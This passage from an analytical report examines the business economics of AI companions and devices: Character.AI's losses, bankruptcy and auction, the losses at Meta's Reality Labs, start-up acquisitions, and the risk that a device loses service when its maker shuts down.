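Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI versions of fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, even though it had very devoted users and no hardware to subsidise. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from a sworn declaration by the company's chief executive, Colin Adams. The service had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent an average of two hours a day on it. In August 2026 it took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and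 $2.5 million from advertising, but it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That is about $7 million a month, more than its revenue in August. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the bill had fallen by half, from $13.8 million a month in 2024. The company saved money by renting cheaper chips and adapting freely available models instead of developing its own.

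| Per monthly user, 2026 | Amount a month |
|---|---|
| Revenue (August) | $0.44 |
| Computing (average, January to August) | $0.58 |

If users really spent two hours a day on the service, computing cost only about one cent an hour. The $3 a month in the earlier example would then be high for a device that only chats in text, though speech, video and agents need more computing. Character.AI lost money because its users brought in even less than that one cent an hour.

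Only about 2.3% of the app's monthly users subscribed, since revenue of $2.8 million a month at the usual price of about $10 implies about 280,000 subscribers. With the same costs and advertising, the company would have needed about 1.1 million subscribers, or 9% of users, to break even. A device maker that expects a quarter of owners to subscribe needs a good reason to think its customers are so different. People who have paid $300 for a device may be more willing to pay a fee than users of a free app, but they may also feel that they have already paid.

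Character.ai's legal troubles make it a less clear test of whether the business can be profitable. Families had sued the company over the deaths of underage users, and from October 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged its business was unsustainable even without the legal costs. Koebler's title goes too far, since one company's losses don't show that no AI service can be profitable. PYMNTS reports that AI companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier.

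In early December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the Character.ai platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. The bid works out at less than $3 per monthly user, although the lawsuits and state regulators' objections must have lowered the price. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

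### How long Meta can wait

Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes headsets and AI glasses, has lost far more than Character.AI ever raised. The annual figures come from Meta's filings, and *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports the latest quarter.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.3 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 2022 | $2.2 billion | $13.7 billion |
| 2023 | $1.9 billion | $16.1 billion |
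| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $17.7 billion |
| 2025 | $2.2 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $0.44 billion | $4.1 billion |

TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) puts the division's total losses at close to $88 billion by mid-2026. The third quarter brought them to about $92 billion.

Much of the money behind these losses goes on research for products that may be years away, and EssilorLuxottica records its own revenue from the glasses it sells, so the losses don't measure what Meta loses on each pair. Revenue fell 6% in the third quarter because Meta sold fewer Quest headsets, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026), so the total doesn't show how the glasses did.

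Reality Labs lost about $45 million a day in that quarter, so in a little over five days it lost as much as Humane had ever raised from investors. Meta could afford this because its apps, including Facebook and Instagram, made an operating profit of $17.1 billion in the same three months. The loss at Reality Labs used up about a quarter of that profit.

Extra years help when a company doesn't yet know what its device is for. Apple had time to turn its watch into a health device, but a start-up selling the same first model might have run out of money. More time doesn't guarantee that people will buy the device, though. Meta has spent more on headsets and glasses than any start-up could, and headset shipments have still fallen since 2021.

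There is also a limit to the losses Meta will accept. It expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 but about $15 billion in 2027. Mark Zuckerberg says Meta will release new virtual reality devices only when it has major breakthroughs, Output Lag reports. Meta now has to divide its money between AI glasses and the AI models they depend on. Heavy spending on data centres left the whole company with a cash outflow of $2.1 billion in the third quarter, and Meta plans to raise money by issuing non-voting shares, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

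### Start-ups that sold themselves

Several start-ups working on AI devices, or on technology for them, have sold themselves to larger companies since early 2025.

| Start-up | Product at the time | Buyer and date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humane | AI Pin | HP, February 2025 | $116 million, for part of the business |
| io | None on sale | OpenAI, May 2025 | About $6.5 billion |
| Bee | $50 recording wristband | Amazon, July 2025 | Not disclosed |
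| Limitless | Recording pendant | Meta, December 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Q.ai | None on sale (technology for interpreting whispered speech) | Apple, January 2026 | Nearly $2 billion, the Financial Times reported |

OpenAI and Apple paid the two highest prices, both for companies that had never sold a device. They were buying designers, engineers and technology, so neither deal is strong evidence of demand for AI gadgets. HP bought Humane's software, patents and staff for about half of what investors had put into the company.

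These sales fit the idea that small companies struggle to pay for the slow early years, but they don't prove it. Founders may sell a healthy company because they get a good offer, and we can't tell whether Bee and Limitless did well because their sale prices are undisclosed. Plaud has built a large subscription business without selling itself, but people who record meetings for work are easier to charge than households that want help with recipes.

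### When the maker stops the service

A device that relies on its maker's servers can stop working when the maker runs out of money, sells itself or changes its plans. Humane gave its customers ten days' notice before their devices lost service. Limitless stopped selling its pendant when Meta bought it, and withdrew its service from several places, including the European Union. It promised owners elsewhere at least one more year of service, which ends this month. Character.AI's users faced a similar risk when the company warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared.

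In December 2024, before these cases, the start-up Embodied announced that it was closing after failing to raise money. Its $799 children's robot, Moxie, needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so parents had to explain to their children that the robot might stop talking. Embodied later released software that let technically skilled owners run the robot themselves.

Even a modest risk that a device's service will end can lead a cautious household not to buy it. Suppose a $250 device is worth $10 a month to a family for three years, or $360 in all. The next table shows the device's average value if the service has a fixed chance of ending permanently each month.

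| Monthly chance that the service ends | Average months of use | Average value | Worth buying at $250? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | $360 | Yes |
| 1% | 30 | $304 | Yes |
| 3% | 22 | $222 | No |

A family that trusts Amazon to keep a service going might buy a device from Amazon but refuse the same one from a start-up. If enough families refuse, the start-up runs out of money, as they feared, even if it could have survived had they all bought the device.

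There is little direct evidence of how many people stay away for this reason. Many may not think about it, and those who do have little information. In 2024, US Federal Trade Commission staff checked the web pages of 184 connected products and, for 89% of them, found no information on how long the maker would provide software updates.

A large company won't necessarily keep a service going either. Amazon shut down its Halo health trackers in 2023, less than three years after launching them, and they stopped working. But it refunded anyone who had bought one in the previous 12 months, compared with Humane's 90 days.

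A start-up could reassure buyers by putting enough money in a protected account to run the service for a fixed period. At $3 a month, three years of service would cost $108 per device, which is more than the $60 margin in the earlier example. The company would have to charge more for the device or find investors willing to leave their money in the account.
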